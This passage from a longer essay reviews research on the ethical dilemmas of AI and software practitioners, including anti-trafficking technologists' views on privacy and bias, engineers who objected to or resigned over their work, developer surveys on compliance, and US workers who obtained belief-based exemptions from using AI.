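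Rattay and colleagues say that the stress had "nowhere to go". Within the team, people could discuss their doubts and review one another's work. Outside it, the legal department handled compliance, but a project could satisfy every regulation and still seem wrong. A manager or politician would have to decide such cases, and other departments mainly wanted the benefits of AI. The team felt responsible for decisions it had no authority to make. Its members also took their unease as a sign that they were using the tools badly, and asked the visiting researcher what they were doing wrong.

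The researchers reply that moral stress is an unavoidable part of taking ethics seriously, and even a sign of growth. They recommend that organisations acknowledge it and hold sessions to discuss it. Their evidence comes from one unusually committed and supportive team that had started using the tools before the researchers arrived, so they cannot tell how much of the stress the tools caused or how common it is elsewhere.

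Research on nurses suggests that if nobody relieves the stress, some people may leave and others may take a narrower view of what they are responsible for. Nadine's team could have felt better by deciding that fines for parked bicycles were not its concern, but it would then have stopped noticing the kind of problem the workshops had taught it to see. Talking about the strain might prevent that, but the team would still need someone with authority over the pavement model to decide how the city may use it.

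## Anti-trafficking technologists in different institutions

Most of the practitioners described so far worked for companies, where the need to make money explains much of the conflict between their beliefs and their actions. Practitioners who build software against human trafficking all want to stop people from exploiting others for labour or sex through force, fraud or coercion. Because they share this moral purpose, their disagreements about what they may do to find or help victims are harder to explain.

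For the preprint *Beyond the principle-practice gap* (November 2026), Do-Ngoc and Carmel interviewed 14 people who designed, built, studied or governed anti-trafficking AI systems. The interviews took place between October 2025 and February 2026 and lasted 30 to 90 minutes each. They sought participants from different settings, including policing, business, research and survivor support. Because the field is small, they identify participants only by letters.

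Trafficking is difficult to observe, and official records cover only victims whom somebody has identified or helped, so developers look for indirect signs. But features of escort advertisements that some tools flag as signs of trafficking also appear in advertisements by people who chose sex work, and supposed signs of labour trafficking appear in ordinary job advertisements for migrants. A developer who decides what counts as a sign therefore also decides whom the police may investigate. Do-Ngoc and Carmel argue that practitioners often make such ethical choices while thinking of them as technical.

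### Institutional logics and moral economies

Do-Ngoc and Carmel explain the disagreements with two ideas from social science. One is the institutional logic that organisations of the same kind tend to share. In *Institutional Logics*, Thornton and Ocasio (2008) quote the sociologist Robert Jackall, who studied ethical conflicts in corporations and defined an institutional logic as "the way a particular social world works". They also borrow the example of a woodcutter, who may be earning a wage, heating a home or enjoying the exercise. The action looks the same in each case but means something different to the woodcutter.

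A logic can also affect which facts people respond to. Thornton and Ocasio's research on American publishers of college textbooks and academic books is an example. Competition for resources was fiercer when editors' values dominated the industry, but publishers did not treat it as a fight. After a market logic took over, competition was weaker but influenced their decisions more.

Institutions approach trafficking in different ways. Police and prosecutors treat it as a crime they must prove, while support organisations treat it as a harm from which people need protection. A company's compliance department treats it as a liability to manage, and people who run shared databases see a problem of scattered information.

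In this study, the other idea, moral economy, is about shared values and has little to do with money. Fassin, in *Moral Economies Revisited*, traces the term to the historian E. P. Thompson, who used it to explain food riots in eighteenth-century England. Thompson argued that the rioters were driven both by hunger and by a belief that merchants had broken an old understanding about fair dealing in times of shortage. Daston (1995), in *The Moral Economy of Science*, applied the term to scientists and defined it as a "web of affect-saturated values", meaning values that a group shares and feels strongly about. For example, scientists may value careful measurement so strongly that careless measurement disgusts them.

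In Do-Ngoc and Carmel's account, a moral economy affects which concerns matter to people, and an institutional logic affects which responses seem legitimate or practical. Both terms are easy to apply too broadly. Thornton and Ocasio complain that "institutional logic" has become a buzzword, and Thompson feared that if values alone made a moral economy, "we will be turning up moral economies everywhere".

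### Four outlooks

The researchers sorted what participants said into four moral economies, which we can call outlooks.

Some participants were mainly concerned with the affected person's safety and worried that a well-meant system could expose that person to more harm. B, a computing researcher who helped develop a tool for asking workers about their conditions, said the developers were "not experts of domains" and wanted to meet the people who would use it.

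Others were mainly concerned with detecting hidden exploitation, and their greatest fear was missing a victim. A, who had a background in law enforcement, looked for unusual patterns across visa categories, travel histories, addresses and financial records. Banks do something similar. The Fuller Project's *AI is transforming the fight against trafficking* describes a case that Santander reported to Britain's National Crime Agency. The bank's head of transaction monitoring said nobody would have detected the activity without AI.

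A third outlook concerns risk to companies. Participant H worked on a platform that rates supply chains as low, medium or high risk, and said that most companies "don't care about it" until investors pressure them. Participant I, who advised charities, doubted that such ratings do much for workers. A company can reduce its risk by avoiding a suspect supplier, but the supplier's workers may be no better off. Participant I saw a similar problem in charities, whose real customer is "the donor" rather than the people they help.

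The last outlook concerns whether the data is valid and who has the authority to interpret it. G, a researcher at an international organisation, warned that a rise in recorded cases may mean only that more people received help. O preferred to ask workers directly and described building a digital platform that paid them for information. O also wondered whether applying Western ideas of human rights in Asia might be "another form of colonialism".

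Some participants held more than one of these outlooks. G, for example, was as concerned with protecting the people in the data as with what the data could show.

### Privacy

Almost everyone in the study valued privacy, but they disagreed about what it required. N worked for a non-profit that had built a chatbot for people who might be victims of exploitation. The designers assumed that "somebody might be using it with an abuser looking over their shoulder". The chatbot therefore has no user accounts and does not collect IP addresses, which can help trace a device. It has a button for leaving quickly, and it resets after two hours without activity. The non-profit's contracts also limit how long outside suppliers may keep data. The drawback is that the chatbot can't remember a returning user's situation and continue from there.

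E, who developed investigative technology in the private sector, wanted as much data as possible. E's sources included internet traffic records, online advertising data and material from the dark web, a part of the internet that hides users' identities. E complied with the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, by keeping this data secure. But E said that where people are being exploited, "they have no right to privacy", and that E would use the data "regardless of any repercussions". When discussing child trafficking, E called protecting data at all costs "kind of a hindrance to the cause".

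It is unclear whether "they" are the exploiters or everyone whose data might help. If E meant only the exploiters, many people would agree, since courts routinely allow the police to search suspects' homes and phones. E could also argue that a trafficked child would want investigators to look at anything that might help. However, investigators do not know who is exploiting whom before they look, so a broad search also covers people who have nothing to do with trafficking. The seriousness of the crime is a good reason to search where there are already grounds for suspicion, but it is not itself a reason to suspect anyone.

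Someone could consistently approve of both N's chatbot, which stores nothing, and E's investigation, which stores a great deal. N's users come forward voluntarily and may stay away if they fear exposure, while E is looking for people who are trying to hide.

K is a better comparison with E because K also built tools for the police, as well as for border agencies. K accepted that linking personal data was useful, but thought that a system that identified individuals posed "a completely different category" of risk. Ruling out such systems would limit investigations, a loss K considered "completely justified for human rights". K's ethical boundary lies between finding patterns and identifying people, so K might be willing to show the police that traffickers often use a certain route, but not to pick out a traveller on it. E seems to recognise no boundary beyond the legal duty to keep the data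 safe.

G's organisation did not share its information about the victims it assisted with law enforcement. G said this was because the unit was "attached to the protection part". This limit was an obligation of G's role, which probably made it easier to defend than a personal objection would have been. To let researchers use the information, G's unit released synthetic data, which are artificial records with the same statistical patterns as the real ones. It also used differential privacy, which adds random variation so that published figures reveal very little about any one person. G conceded that somebody might one day reverse the process, and proposed to deal with that if it happened.

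### What K's academic background adds

K noticed problems that A and E did not raise or treated as minor. K warned that agencies that buy a system without knowing how its developers built it may be getting one trained on biased data. By contrast, A regarded bias in the data as "noise", to be dealt with like any other technical imperfection. K also pointed to the "grey area" between trafficking, smuggling and illegal immigration. Tools meant to find victims could easily lead the authorities to migrants who have not been exploited, and who may be deported as a result.

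K also questioned the categories. Border agencies often treat women and children as the most vulnerable, and K objected that under such a rule "men can never have high vulnerability". A man in forced labour could therefore receive a low score because of the definition of vulnerability, even if the rest of the model was accurate. K proposed adding a stronger humanitarian element to security checks and worked on a different model of vulnerability.

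Do-Ngoc and Carmel suggest that K's academic training and work in several professional settings may have given K more than one way of interpreting the problem. This is plausible given Daston's argument that apprentices in a science learn ways of feeling as well as ways of seeing. A researcher who has spent years asking whether categories measure what they are supposed to measure will probably find it hard to use the category "vulnerable" without questioning it.

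But K also worked in academia, with the police and border agencies as partners, while E worked in the private sector. K may have accepted limits on investigation partly because an academic does not have to explain to a victim's family why the police found nobody. Since their training, employers and tasks all differed, we cannot tell from two people how much of the difference in their views came from training. K shows that someone can work closely with the police, and want their tools to be useful, without adopting E's view of privacy.

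### From noticing a concern to building it in

An ethical concern affects a system only if it passes through four stages, which Do-Ngoc and Carmel call perception, judgement, situated action and socio-technical materialisation. Someone has to notice a problem, judge that it matters enough, act on it, and build the answer into the system or the rules for using it. People often return to an earlier stage when they learn something new.

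One of B's concerns passed through all four stages. Some of the workers who used B's tool had similar names, and frontline staff supported taking photographs to tell them apart. The developers noticed that photographs might also put workers at risk, weighed "the value versus the risk of harm", and judged that photographs were not in the workers' interest. They were able to act on this judgement, and the finished tool takes no photographs. It also restricts access to voice recordings. B said that working in a research institute gave the team the "luxury of time" for fieldwork and revisions.

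The tool later moved to another institution and expanded into more countries, with new questions and languages. The finished system alone does not show what its makers decided not to collect, so at each move a new team could add photographs without knowing why the first team had rejected them. Do-Ngoc and Carmel therefore recommend that developers record the options they turn down.

Other concerns stopped at the first stage or never reached it. When the interviewer asked A whether demographic indicators could lead to profiling by nationality or race, A replied, "I don't know how much more to add to that, sorry." Human Rights Watch's *Using AI to Fight Trafficking Is Dangerous* (2024) had already warned publicly that language models built on stereotypes would make harm worse, after the US State Department encouraged technology companies to use algorithms to detect trafficking.

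People can also notice a concern and decide that something else matters more, as E did with privacy. H wanted to help exploited workers and had long been involved in charity, but said that "we still need to drive revenue first".

D reached the third stage but could not go further. In an academic setting, D was developing a prototype to estimate the risk of forced labour at sea from vessel data and administrative records. D worried that treating people as data would remove the context of their lives and perhaps deprive them of "their own autonomy or agency". D concluded that acting responsibly meant spending time with the people who would use the tool or be affected by it, but the fellowship supporting the work provided no money, contacts or authority for this. D later lost motivation, and the prototype remained unfinished.

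This was not necessarily bad for the people at sea, since an unfinished tool could not lead anyone to misjudge them. But D's concern did not improve the tool, and a developer with fewer doubts might have finished it.

L, a software engineer, stopped at the same stage for a different reason. L held that "it's always on the applicator of that technology to question the ethics", because its creator never knows how people will apply it. Developers of general-purpose components say much the same, but L had a weaker case than most of them because L's tools collected and analysed online data for investigations. L knew roughly what the tools were for, but not which investigator would use them or against whom.

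However, L did wonder how a tool could stay in use long enough after its maker's involvement ended to show whether it did good or harm. With hindsight, L would have looked for "a good customer" who would keep using the tools after the programme ended. Choosing a customer is an ethical decision about how people will use a technology, so L had in effect accepted some of the responsibility that L's general principle assigned to others. D needed resources, whereas L would have needed to change that principle or have an employer who made choosing customers part of the job.

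E also passed some responsibility to the courts, which would decide after "multiple layers of validation". This protects people whose cases come to trial. But if the software wrongly connects someone with trafficking, and investigators watch them for months but never charge them, that person would have no hearing at which to object.

Concerns can still disappear at the last stage. K's model of vulnerability saw little use. F, who developed data tools for charities, had seen tools fall out of use after staff left. E did build in some safeguards, including checks for bias and audits of where the data came from. These checks concern whether the results are reliable, but a reliable system can still use data that its makers should never have collected.

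### Whether institutions shape what people notice

Do-Ngoc and Carmel infer from these differences that institutions and professions shape what practitioners recognise as an ethical problem. If they are right, training people in general principles will not help much, because someone can support fairness and never connect it with their own work.

The researchers' evidence about noticing concerns is thinner than their evidence about the later stages. E had noticed privacy concerns and L had noticed possible misuse, and both explained why they did not treat these as their problem. The main example of an unnoticed concern is A's reply about profiling, which has other explanations. A may have understood the question and preferred not to discuss racial profiling with academics. The words "add to that" may also mean that A thought an earlier answer had covered it. The researchers describe A's concern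 as difficult to articulate, but one short reply is not enough to show why.

The argument is also partly circular. The researchers identified the four outlooks from the harms that people emphasised, so it is no surprise that people with a detection outlook emphasised undetected victims. To show that the institution was responsible, a researcher would need to establish its logic from separate evidence. Thornton and Ocasio describe how Scott and colleagues did this for American health care, counting the terms used in professional and managerial publications to track the rise and decline of each logic. A researcher could analyse the training manuals of police forces and support charities in the same way, then show staff from both types of organisation the same proposed system and record which problems they raised without prompting.

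The sample is too small to separate the institution's influence from other influences. Fourteen people cannot represent so many settings, and only A is listed as working in law enforcement, partly at a start-up. E and H both worked in the private sector, yet E thought mainly about finding victims and H about companies' exposure to risk. The products they worked on may explain their concerns better than their sector does. Do-Ngoc and Carmel accept that people in similar settings can raise different concerns, and they present the study as a way to develop theory, not as a basis for general claims about police or companies. They also relied on what participants told them and did not observe anyone at work.

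### The people whom the tools affect

No survivors or exploited workers took part in the study, so it cannot show whether N or E better understood what such people want. In *Ethics and Efficacy of Unsolicited Anti-Trafficking SMS Outreach*, Bhalerao, McDonald and colleagues (2022) compared the views of developers and people in the sex industry on another technology. This was a platform that collects phone numbers from online advertisements for sex work, which organisations then use to text many people at once with offers of help. They interviewed six of its developers, 24 people who worked in the sex industry, and 17 people from organisations that contact sex workers, most of which used the platform.

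Staff liked the platform's reach. One said volunteers had needed two hours to contact 25 people by hand and could now reach hundreds "with a few buttons". Only about 5% of recipients replied. Staff knew they were sending many unwanted messages, but they did not think this was harmful. Some workers disagreed. One felt that "my privacy has been compromised", and another had received a message outside the working hours listed in her advertisement. Some feared that hostile police officers might get their details.

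Staff and sex workers could also interpret the same event differently. Staff found that phone numbers often passed to somebody else, and guessed that a trafficker had taken the phone. The workers explained that some of them shared a phone, and others rented a temporary number, which the company later gave to a new customer. Religious organisations believed that sex workers often asked for prayer, but the platform's makers found very few such requests, if any, when they examined the outcomes of the text conversations.

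This gives stronger evidence than A's reply did that an organisation's purpose can affect what its staff see, because Bhalerao and colleagues could compare the staff's interpretation with the workers' accounts. It also shows that staff who focus on protecting people can still miss what troubles them. N's organisation had designed its chatbot with people who had experience of exploitation, which may explain why it anticipated that an abuser might be in the room.

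E could fairly reply that the sex workers in the study had varying degrees of control over their work, but only one was a survivor of severe trafficking. The others could explain what receiving unwanted messages is like, but they could not speak for someone held captive, who might gladly give up some privacy to be found. Any system that searches widely for such victims will burden other people, and its makers need to hear from both groups to judge whether the benefit is worth it.

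Researchers also have moral economies, and this team's views changed during the project without anyone needing to change employer. They began by asking how to make the texting more effective. After colleagues who knew more about research on sex work joined, the team started asking how everyone involved experienced the messages. By the time of the analysis, the whole team opposed arresting adults for sex work, and they acknowledge that some interviewees may have held opinions that nobody on the team shared.

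Do-Ngoc and Carmel recommend giving affected people a lasting way to influence a design, with funding for continued contact and a way to challenge decisions. A single consultation is easy to ignore. Their proposal would have helped D, who wanted continued contact with affected people but could not pay for it. It would help E less unless someone also had the authority to refuse a data source.

### Whether people chose settings that suited them

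Selection may also explain some of the differences between participants. N had experience in survivor services, and E may have gone into investigations because E already cared more about catching traffickers than about privacy.

Besides the English study of police recruits' values, other researchers have followed recruits over time, with mixed results. *A Longitudinal Study of the Effects of Academy Socialization on Police Integrity* (2021) covered 655 recruits at several American academies. By the end of training, they rated misconduct as less serious than they had at the start, and were more tolerant of covering up for colleagues and of "noble cause" misconduct, which means breaking rules to get a good result. E's argument about privacy has something in common with the noble-cause idea, although E did keep to the GDPR. *Impact of Police Academy Training on Recruits' Integrity*, by contrast,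 found that recruits started with above-average integrity scores and that training did not change those scores significantly. Oberfield, in *Socialization and Self-Selection*, followed officers through their first two years and concluded that their views on using force came from both the job and what they brought to it.

None of these recruits built software, and they came to rate misconduct as less serious, which is different from failing to notice it. But if selection and experience both matter for technologists too, an employer who wanted more people like K could try to hire them or send existing staff to work in another setting for a while.

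F's career offers some support for the second approach. F had worked for charities before gaining technical expertise, and said such organisations emailed one another spreadsheets about survivors without adequate safeguards because "they didn't even have that knowledge". F said of the earlier work, "you didn't know what you didn't know, so you did your best." F was recalling this years later and had chosen to learn the technical side, perhaps out of an existing unease. Still, F gave no sign of having cared less about survivors then, and seems to have missed the danger because nobody had taught F how data can leak.

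## Software engineers who objected to their work

Some practitioners, unlike F, see a problem clearly from the start, tell their employer, and are ordered to carry on. In *It's about power*, Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) studied what software engineers do in this position. For 87 days in 2022, they surveyed people about whether they had ever had ethical concerns about software they had to work on, and what they had done about it. They received 115 responses and interviewed 21 respondents. Like Orr and Davis, they did not define ethics for the participants.

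The respondents had been coding for 17 years on average. Only one of the 21 interviewees worked for one of the largest technology companies at the time. Most of the others were contractors, sold software to other businesses, or wrote it for organisations outside the technology industry.

The most common concern was military use, which 17 respondents mentioned. Five had worked on navigation software for autonomous drones. Most feared that their work would injure or kill people, and several had political objections to the armed forces that used it. Fourteen respondents wrote about privacy. One had worked on a sign-up form that stored what people typed before they pressed "submit", the same practice that troubled John about the recruitment website. Thirteen objected to advertising, including an interface that falsely showed stock as "almost out". Eleven objected to surveillance, such as a system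 that measured how well supermarket shelf stackers stayed on task.

Military use worried the students surveyed by Abdalla and colleagues less than any other issue. Widder and colleagues sought people with ethical concerns and recruited some of them through online channels about software ethics, so the contrast between these engineers and the students does not show that engineers become more concerned about military use with experience.

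### From a bug to the company's purpose

Widder and colleagues also sorted the concerns by scope, meaning how much of the organisation's plans each one called into question. The narrowest were about bugs, where the software fails to do what the organisation itself wants. One engineer noticed a fault in a simulation of construction cranes. Several cranes had recently been in well-publicised accidents and everyone was "super on edge" about accuracy, so the organisation investigated and found a data entry error.

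A feature is harder to challenge because somebody wanted it. One engineer worked on workplace compliance software, and his boss wanted the app to show where employees were at all times, although most of them had installed it on their own phones. The engineer suggested turning off tracking whenever someone left the work site. His manager agreed that the company should not monitor people's comings and goings, but rejected the change as too much work.

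Sometimes engineers object to the whole product. A contractor at a marketing consultancy had to build a model to find customers likely to take on "unsustainable amounts of debt", so that a client could profit from high-interest loans. Better engineering would not have solved the problem, because it would only have made the model more effective at finding these customers.

The broadest concerns were about an organisation's purpose. One interviewee, who worked on fraud prevention at a payday lender, objected to payday lending but not to his own task. Raising this would have meant asking the founders to close the company, and he expected them to reply, "Alright, leave, I guess."

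Wider concerns are harder to resolve because the employer must do more to address them. One manager can usually approve a bug fix, and the employer benefits from it. Cancelling a product loses revenue, and few people have the authority to do it. An engineer who objects to the company's purpose may have nobody there to appeal to, since its leaders' job is to pursue that purpose.

But the scope of a concern only roughly predicts whether an employer will act on it. A virtual-reality developer suggested making her product usable with one hand, a modest improvement that would have added some work, and was told that "nobody asked for it". A machine learning researcher achieved a much larger change, which saved his employer work. He worried about bias and surveillance in a project meant to identify the people in photographs. He told his managers that they had too few staff for this and persuaded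 them to build a system that only checks whether two photographs show the same person. The amount of work a change creates for the employer therefore seems to matter at least as much as the scope of the concern.

### Exit and voice

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people disappointed by an organisation can leave, which he called exit, or complain and try to change it, which he called voice. A complaint carries more weight if the person making it could plausibly leave. But if leaving is easy, the people who care most may go first, and the organisation loses the critics most likely to improve it. Loyalty makes people put off leaving and try complaining.

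Engineers who proposed technical fixes or made business arguments were using voice. An interviewee in the aid sector also used voice, out of worry that a job-matching service was not vetting employers properly. The interviewee told senior managers to spend more on the problem or "pump the brakes", and quoted the organisation's code of ethics. The same person recalled raising an ethical concern with a director, who answered that the aid sector was small and that the interviewee's career in it was "pretty much over".

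Other engineers refused to do the work, sometimes without telling anyone. One, whose job was to get emails past spam filters, deliberately built a poor system. Another only pretended to complete a task. To the categories of exit and voice, later researchers added neglect, for people who stay but let their work slide. Widder and colleagues found that neglect came from feeling powerless and that people often looked for another job at the same time. It may delay a harmful product, but the employer never hears the objection, and a colleague can repair the code.

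A few people asked to move to another project. One said, "I didn't kill the project, but I also didn't contribute to it." Reassignment lets engineers leave a project without leaving their employer, but usually only if the organisation has other work to offer, and engineers felt they needed seniority to ask for it. One respondent's company had a policy that nobody had to work on software for military use. Under such a policy, even a junior engineer can decline without having to win an argument, which Francine had to do when she objected to the border client.

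An ultimatum combines an objection with a threat to leave. An engineer who worked on hospital software thought managers were rushing out an update that could harm patients. He told his manager to write him up or fire him, because he was "not going to put patients' lives at risk". The managers then reconsidered whether they needed the update. Another interviewee thought ultimatums worked better when many employees made them together, because a company can't easily do without a large part of its staff.

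Resignation was usually a last resort. One respondent raised concerns with executives, started an ethics discussion group for employees, and left after seeing no progress. The company lost someone who was trying to improve it, which is the loss Hirschman described.

Resignations had mixed effects on projects. The contractor who objected to the debt model was the only person on the team with serious software skills, and doubted the others could put the model into use. The engineer who objected to location tracking heard after he resigned that the client had cancelled the project. He thought a resignation could make a consultancy look unable to manage its work. Widder and colleagues mention that Palantir, a data analysis company, kept its contract with US immigration authorities even though its chief executive said some of his favourite employees had left over it. An engineer who leaves a small,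 struggling project seems more likely to stop it than one who leaves a large company with a valuable contract.

One respondent turned down a contract and regretted it after the company hired someone else. He came to think he should have accepted the work and done it badly. His reasoning starts from the students' replaceability argument but reaches a different conclusion. However, he would have had to deceive the company, and a badly built version of a harmful system can still hurt people.

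Turning down a job is easier than resigning from one, but those who did so still gave things up. One person loved game development but would not work for a company involved in gambling. When the researchers asked another what had made it harder to act, the answer was "Just the big bag of money." An employer that gets fewer applications may also never learn that ethics was the reason.

People who had already specialised found it harder to change direction. An engineer who wanted to stop building war simulations found that his experience appealed mainly to other companies in the same industry. Another decided that weapons work conflicted with his new Buddhist faith. Defence contracts were so common in his area that he thought he might have to move to another state, and he began asking interviewers what their companies made before accepting a job.

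### From concern to resignation

One interviewee's story shows how the different responses can follow one another. He was a consultant on software that decided whether a property was eligible for insurance. The client wanted it to round down the property's GPS coordinates, and he realised this would wrongly deny some people cover.

If the software kept only two decimal places, a house at 38.0479 degrees north would appear at 38.04 degrees, almost 900 metres further south. If the house stood on a hill with a river to the south, the software could place it on the flood plain and reject it. The error would affect only properties near the boundary of a risk zone, but their owners might never learn why the insurer had turned them down.

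He had lost many of his own belongings in a flood, which gave him a personal reason to take this seriously. He proposed that the software return a third result, "maybe need to check further", for properties right on the boundary, instead of only accepting or rejecting them.

He raised this with the client, which he called "one of the most terrifying moments in my life". She cut him off, said she did not care, and told him to do the work. His manager then reprimanded him for speaking out of turn, because a consultant was not supposed to challenge the client. The manager did not address whether he was right about the rounding. When the manager threatened to fire him unless he built the feature, he resigned.

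He was also the engineer who had found the fault in the crane simulations. Both errors he reported could hurt people, and his values were presumably much the same each time. One organisation investigated the crane fault, which could have embarrassed it badly. The other threatened his job over the insurance error, where the client apparently expected to lose little by rejecting a few extra homes. We have only his account, and the client may have had reasons she did not explain, but the comparison suggests that whether an objection succeeds depends heavily on who would bear the consequences of the error.

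The conflict left him anxious, depressed and more cynical. He tried not to get too involved in new jobs so that it would be easier to "cut and run" if somebody asked him to do something unethical. This may also have made him less likely to build the relationships that make objections effective. In another consulting job, he trusted his client and felt safe raising concerns.

### What limited engineers' power

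Software engineers have more bargaining power than most employees. The insurance consultant said every developer he knew had found work quickly, even after the 2008 financial crash. He argued that developers therefore had a duty to be "sticks in the mud about ethics". Many others felt much less secure.

Money was the most obvious reason some respondents found it harder to act than others. Those who found it hard mentioned their families, high prices and the need to survive. Those who found it easier mentioned savings, low debts or having nobody else to support. One interviewee no longer needed his salary because he had received life insurance money after his father died. The insurance consultant's parents had said they would keep him from ending up on the street.

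Precarity may also influence what people think is right. The engineer at the payday lender said that with dependants or a medical condition, you can "talk yourself into" believing there is no real choice. Such a person might start with a firm boundary, find it too hard to keep, and gradually stop seeing the work as wrong.

He also described Indian engineers in the United States on H-1B visas, which depend on having an employer. If they lose their jobs, they have to find new ones quickly or leave the country, so they take "whatever is available". He said he would leave a job only if he had another lined up. An ultimatum is a weak tactic for someone in this position, because the employer knows how much the engineer would lose by carrying it out.

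Workplace culture affected whether people spoke up. Some found it easier where colleagues trusted one another or executives were readily available. More described hostile or hierarchical workplaces, or senior people who called ethics discussions a waste of time.

Friendly bosses could also make objecting harder. One respondent held back partly because "the boss was a friendly chap", and another because the owners had tried to bond with staff. An interviewee who worked remotely said that feeling disconnected from his manager helped him raise his concerns, because he cared less about the manager's opinion.

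This seems to contradict the experience of the insurance consultant, who felt safest with a client he got on well with, but trusting someone to listen is different from wanting to avoid hurting their feelings. An engineer can feel safe objecting to a friendly manager who has shown that criticism is welcome. If the manager is merely pleasant, objecting can feel like a betrayal, and the engineer has no evidence that it would help.

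The employer's need for money also limited what people could achieve. One interviewee's former employer had sold user data to advertisers when it was desperate for revenue. The interviewee thought almost any business would rather do something "uncomfortable" than close. Some interviewees believed ethical problems were easier to resolve in government or at non-profits, but the interviewee in the aid sector said one project's donors mainly wanted to keep refugees in the Middle East and out of Europe.

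Consultants also had to please their clients. The engineer who challenged the hospital update had also resigned from a consulting project after being asked to do something illegal. He explained that if a client wants something you would rather not do, "too bad", because a consultancy's future contracts depend on getting along with its clients.

All of this can cause moral stress. The insurance consultant, who had quit several jobs over ethical concerns, was once so upset that he vomited in the car park before work. Others described depression or feeling like outcasts. Finding colleagues with similar concerns helped at least one of them.

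Widder and colleagues conclude that ethics training and checklists should focus less on helping engineers spot problems and more on helping them gain the power to solve them, including by acting together. Their interviews support the point about power. But the interviews cannot show that spotting problems matters less, because the researchers asked for people who already had a concern and so would have missed engineers who had never noticed a problem.

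### How many would build it anyway

Objecting may be less common than it seems to someone who reads only about objectors. For *A New Digital Divide?* (Miklian and Hoelscher, 2025), a polling firm surveyed 421 software developers in Silicon Valley and the wider San Francisco Bay Area in mid-2024. The researchers asked the developers what they would do if they "felt pressure to restrict certain human freedoms or liberties", for example by creating a security feature that could be used to watch citizens. Of the 421, 74% said they would still build it, and 26% said they would refuse or take the matter to someone more senior.

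Yet about 80% of the same developers agreed that software developers face ethical issues in their work, and more than half regretted the social impact of a project at their current company. Miklian and Hoelscher suggest that developers may comply because of pressure at work, a sense of duty, or a belief that someone else would do the job. These are reasonable guesses, but the question did not cover developers' reasons.

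The question was hypothetical, so respondents could say they would refuse without facing any consequences, and the true rate of compliance could be higher than 74%. But people might also resist a real request more strongly if they knew details such as which police force wanted the feature, or that a colleague had already objected.

The example was also vague. Many ordinary security features, such as login records, could help somebody watch citizens. A developer willing to build login records with strict limits on access might give the same answer as one willing to build a tool for the secret police.

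People within each of the two groups would also act differently. Miklian and Hoelscher report that more than half of those working on social media or advertising would build the feature "without significant objection", which suggests that some of the other developers in the 74% would object first and then comply. The 26% includes people who would refuse outright and people who would raise the matter with someone more senior, some of whom might build the feature if their managers insisted.

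The sample is another problem. If the 421 developers had been chosen at random, the true figure would probably lie within about four percentage points of 74%. But that margin accounts only for chance in who was selected. People who answer a survey on their phones may differ from people who ignore it, which could make the figure too high or too low. Miklian and Hoelscher describe their results as exploratory, and Silicon Valley is an unusual place.

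*People, Power and Technology* (Miller and Coldicutt, 2019), a British survey of 1,010 technology workers for the think tank Doteveryone, found that about 28% had seen a decision about a technology that they thought could harm people or society. Only 10% of this group said they had done nothing. About half had raised the matter with colleagues, 47% had told a manager or the human resources department, and 29% had reported it to an outside body, with some doing more than one of these. Eighteen per cent of this group, or about 5% of everyone surveyed, had left the company as a result.

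The British and Californian results are compatible, even though the British workers appear much more defiant. A developer who complains to a manager and then builds the feature counts as having taken action by the British measure but as having complied by the Californian one. The British workers were also reporting on themselves, and people may remember objecting more readily than staying silent. Leaving was also less risky for them than it would be in a weak job market, because 93% of British technology employers were struggling to recruit at the time. Neither survey shows how many people objected and then did the work anyway, which may be the most common outcome.

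### Who speaks up and who gets a hearing

*Who Speaks for Ethics?* (Olson, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 217 software practitioners through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. Of the 181 who answered the relevant question, 68 (38%) said their employer had asked them to contribute to software they considered unethical. The sample was not random, but it gives a better idea of how widespread such requests are than accounts from people who came forward because they had a story to tell.

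Of the 123 respondents who thought their employer's software had ethical problems, 61 per cent felt that the employer valued their opinions on these problems. About a quarter said they could rarely or never intervene, and a similar share said that their views rarely or never influenced the final product.

People who often shared their views with senior colleagues also tended to say those views had an effect. This may be because speaking up works, or because people speak up mainly where they know someone will listen. The survey cannot distinguish these explanations, and both are probably partly true.

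Women were more likely than men to share their views with senior colleagues and to feel their employer valued their opinions. Black respondents were more likely than white ones to say their feedback had changed the product. Olson and colleagues conclude that marginalised practitioners are more sensitive to ethical problems and better able to address them. This conclusion is surprising given the accounts of ethics specialists such as Ayesha, who received racist and misogynistic replies when she spoke up.

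The make-up of the sample may explain the difference. The two largest groups were 62 white men from the Global North (roughly, the richer countries) and 61 Black women from the Global South. The researchers found that race, nationality and country of residence were closely associated, with values above 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. The survey therefore cannot separate the effect of being Black or a woman from the effect of working in, for example, an African country rather than a European one.

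About a third of the respondents lived in Africa, where a Black employee usually belongs to the majority. We can learn little from their experience about that of a Black woman in a mostly white American company. Olson and colleagues recognise that these characteristics overlap, and when they tested combinations of them, many of the differences were between men from the Global North and women from the Global South. Employers in different countries may simply handle ethics differently. Black respondents, for example, were also more likely to say that their employer had discussed ethical issues when they joined.

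### Exemptions on grounds of belief

Most of the engineers who refused a task had to rely on their own bargaining power, but in 2026 two workers in the United States obtained formal exemptions from using AI because of their beliefs. Erin Maus, a software engineer in North Carolina, belongs to Unitarian Universalism, a liberal religious movement without a fixed creed. Her employer granted the exemption in May, after she raised religious, environmental and ethical objections. David Durman, who helps researchers at the University of Kentucky apply for grants, is a humanist and does not believe in a god. The university granted his request in September.

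Durman thinks that handing decisions over to AI weakens people's ability to reason and to take responsibility for what they do. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *As bosses push workers to use AI* that colleagues and managers had made "mounting suggestions" about using the technology, but nobody had ordered Durman to use it. He applied in case it became compulsory.

Both requests relied on Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids religious discrimination at work. Employers must make reasonable adjustments for employees' religious beliefs unless this would cause undue hardship. Mollman (2026) explains in *Can you get a religious exemption from using AI at work?* that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the law, also counts sincerely held moral and ethical beliefs. In *Groff v. DeJoy* (2023), the Supreme Court made it harder for employers to refuse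 by requiring them to show that an adjustment would substantially increase their costs, given the nature and size of the business.

The employee does not have to prove the belief is correct or that others of the same faith share it. Nugent (2026), in *The right to not use AI at work*, points out that Durman could read an AI system's output and still apply his own judgement, and that another humanist might think it wrong not to use a tool that makes people more productive. These objections are fair, but they would matter little in a legal dispute. According to the law firm Seyfarth, the EEOC tells employers to assume a belief is sincere unless they have objective evidence against it.

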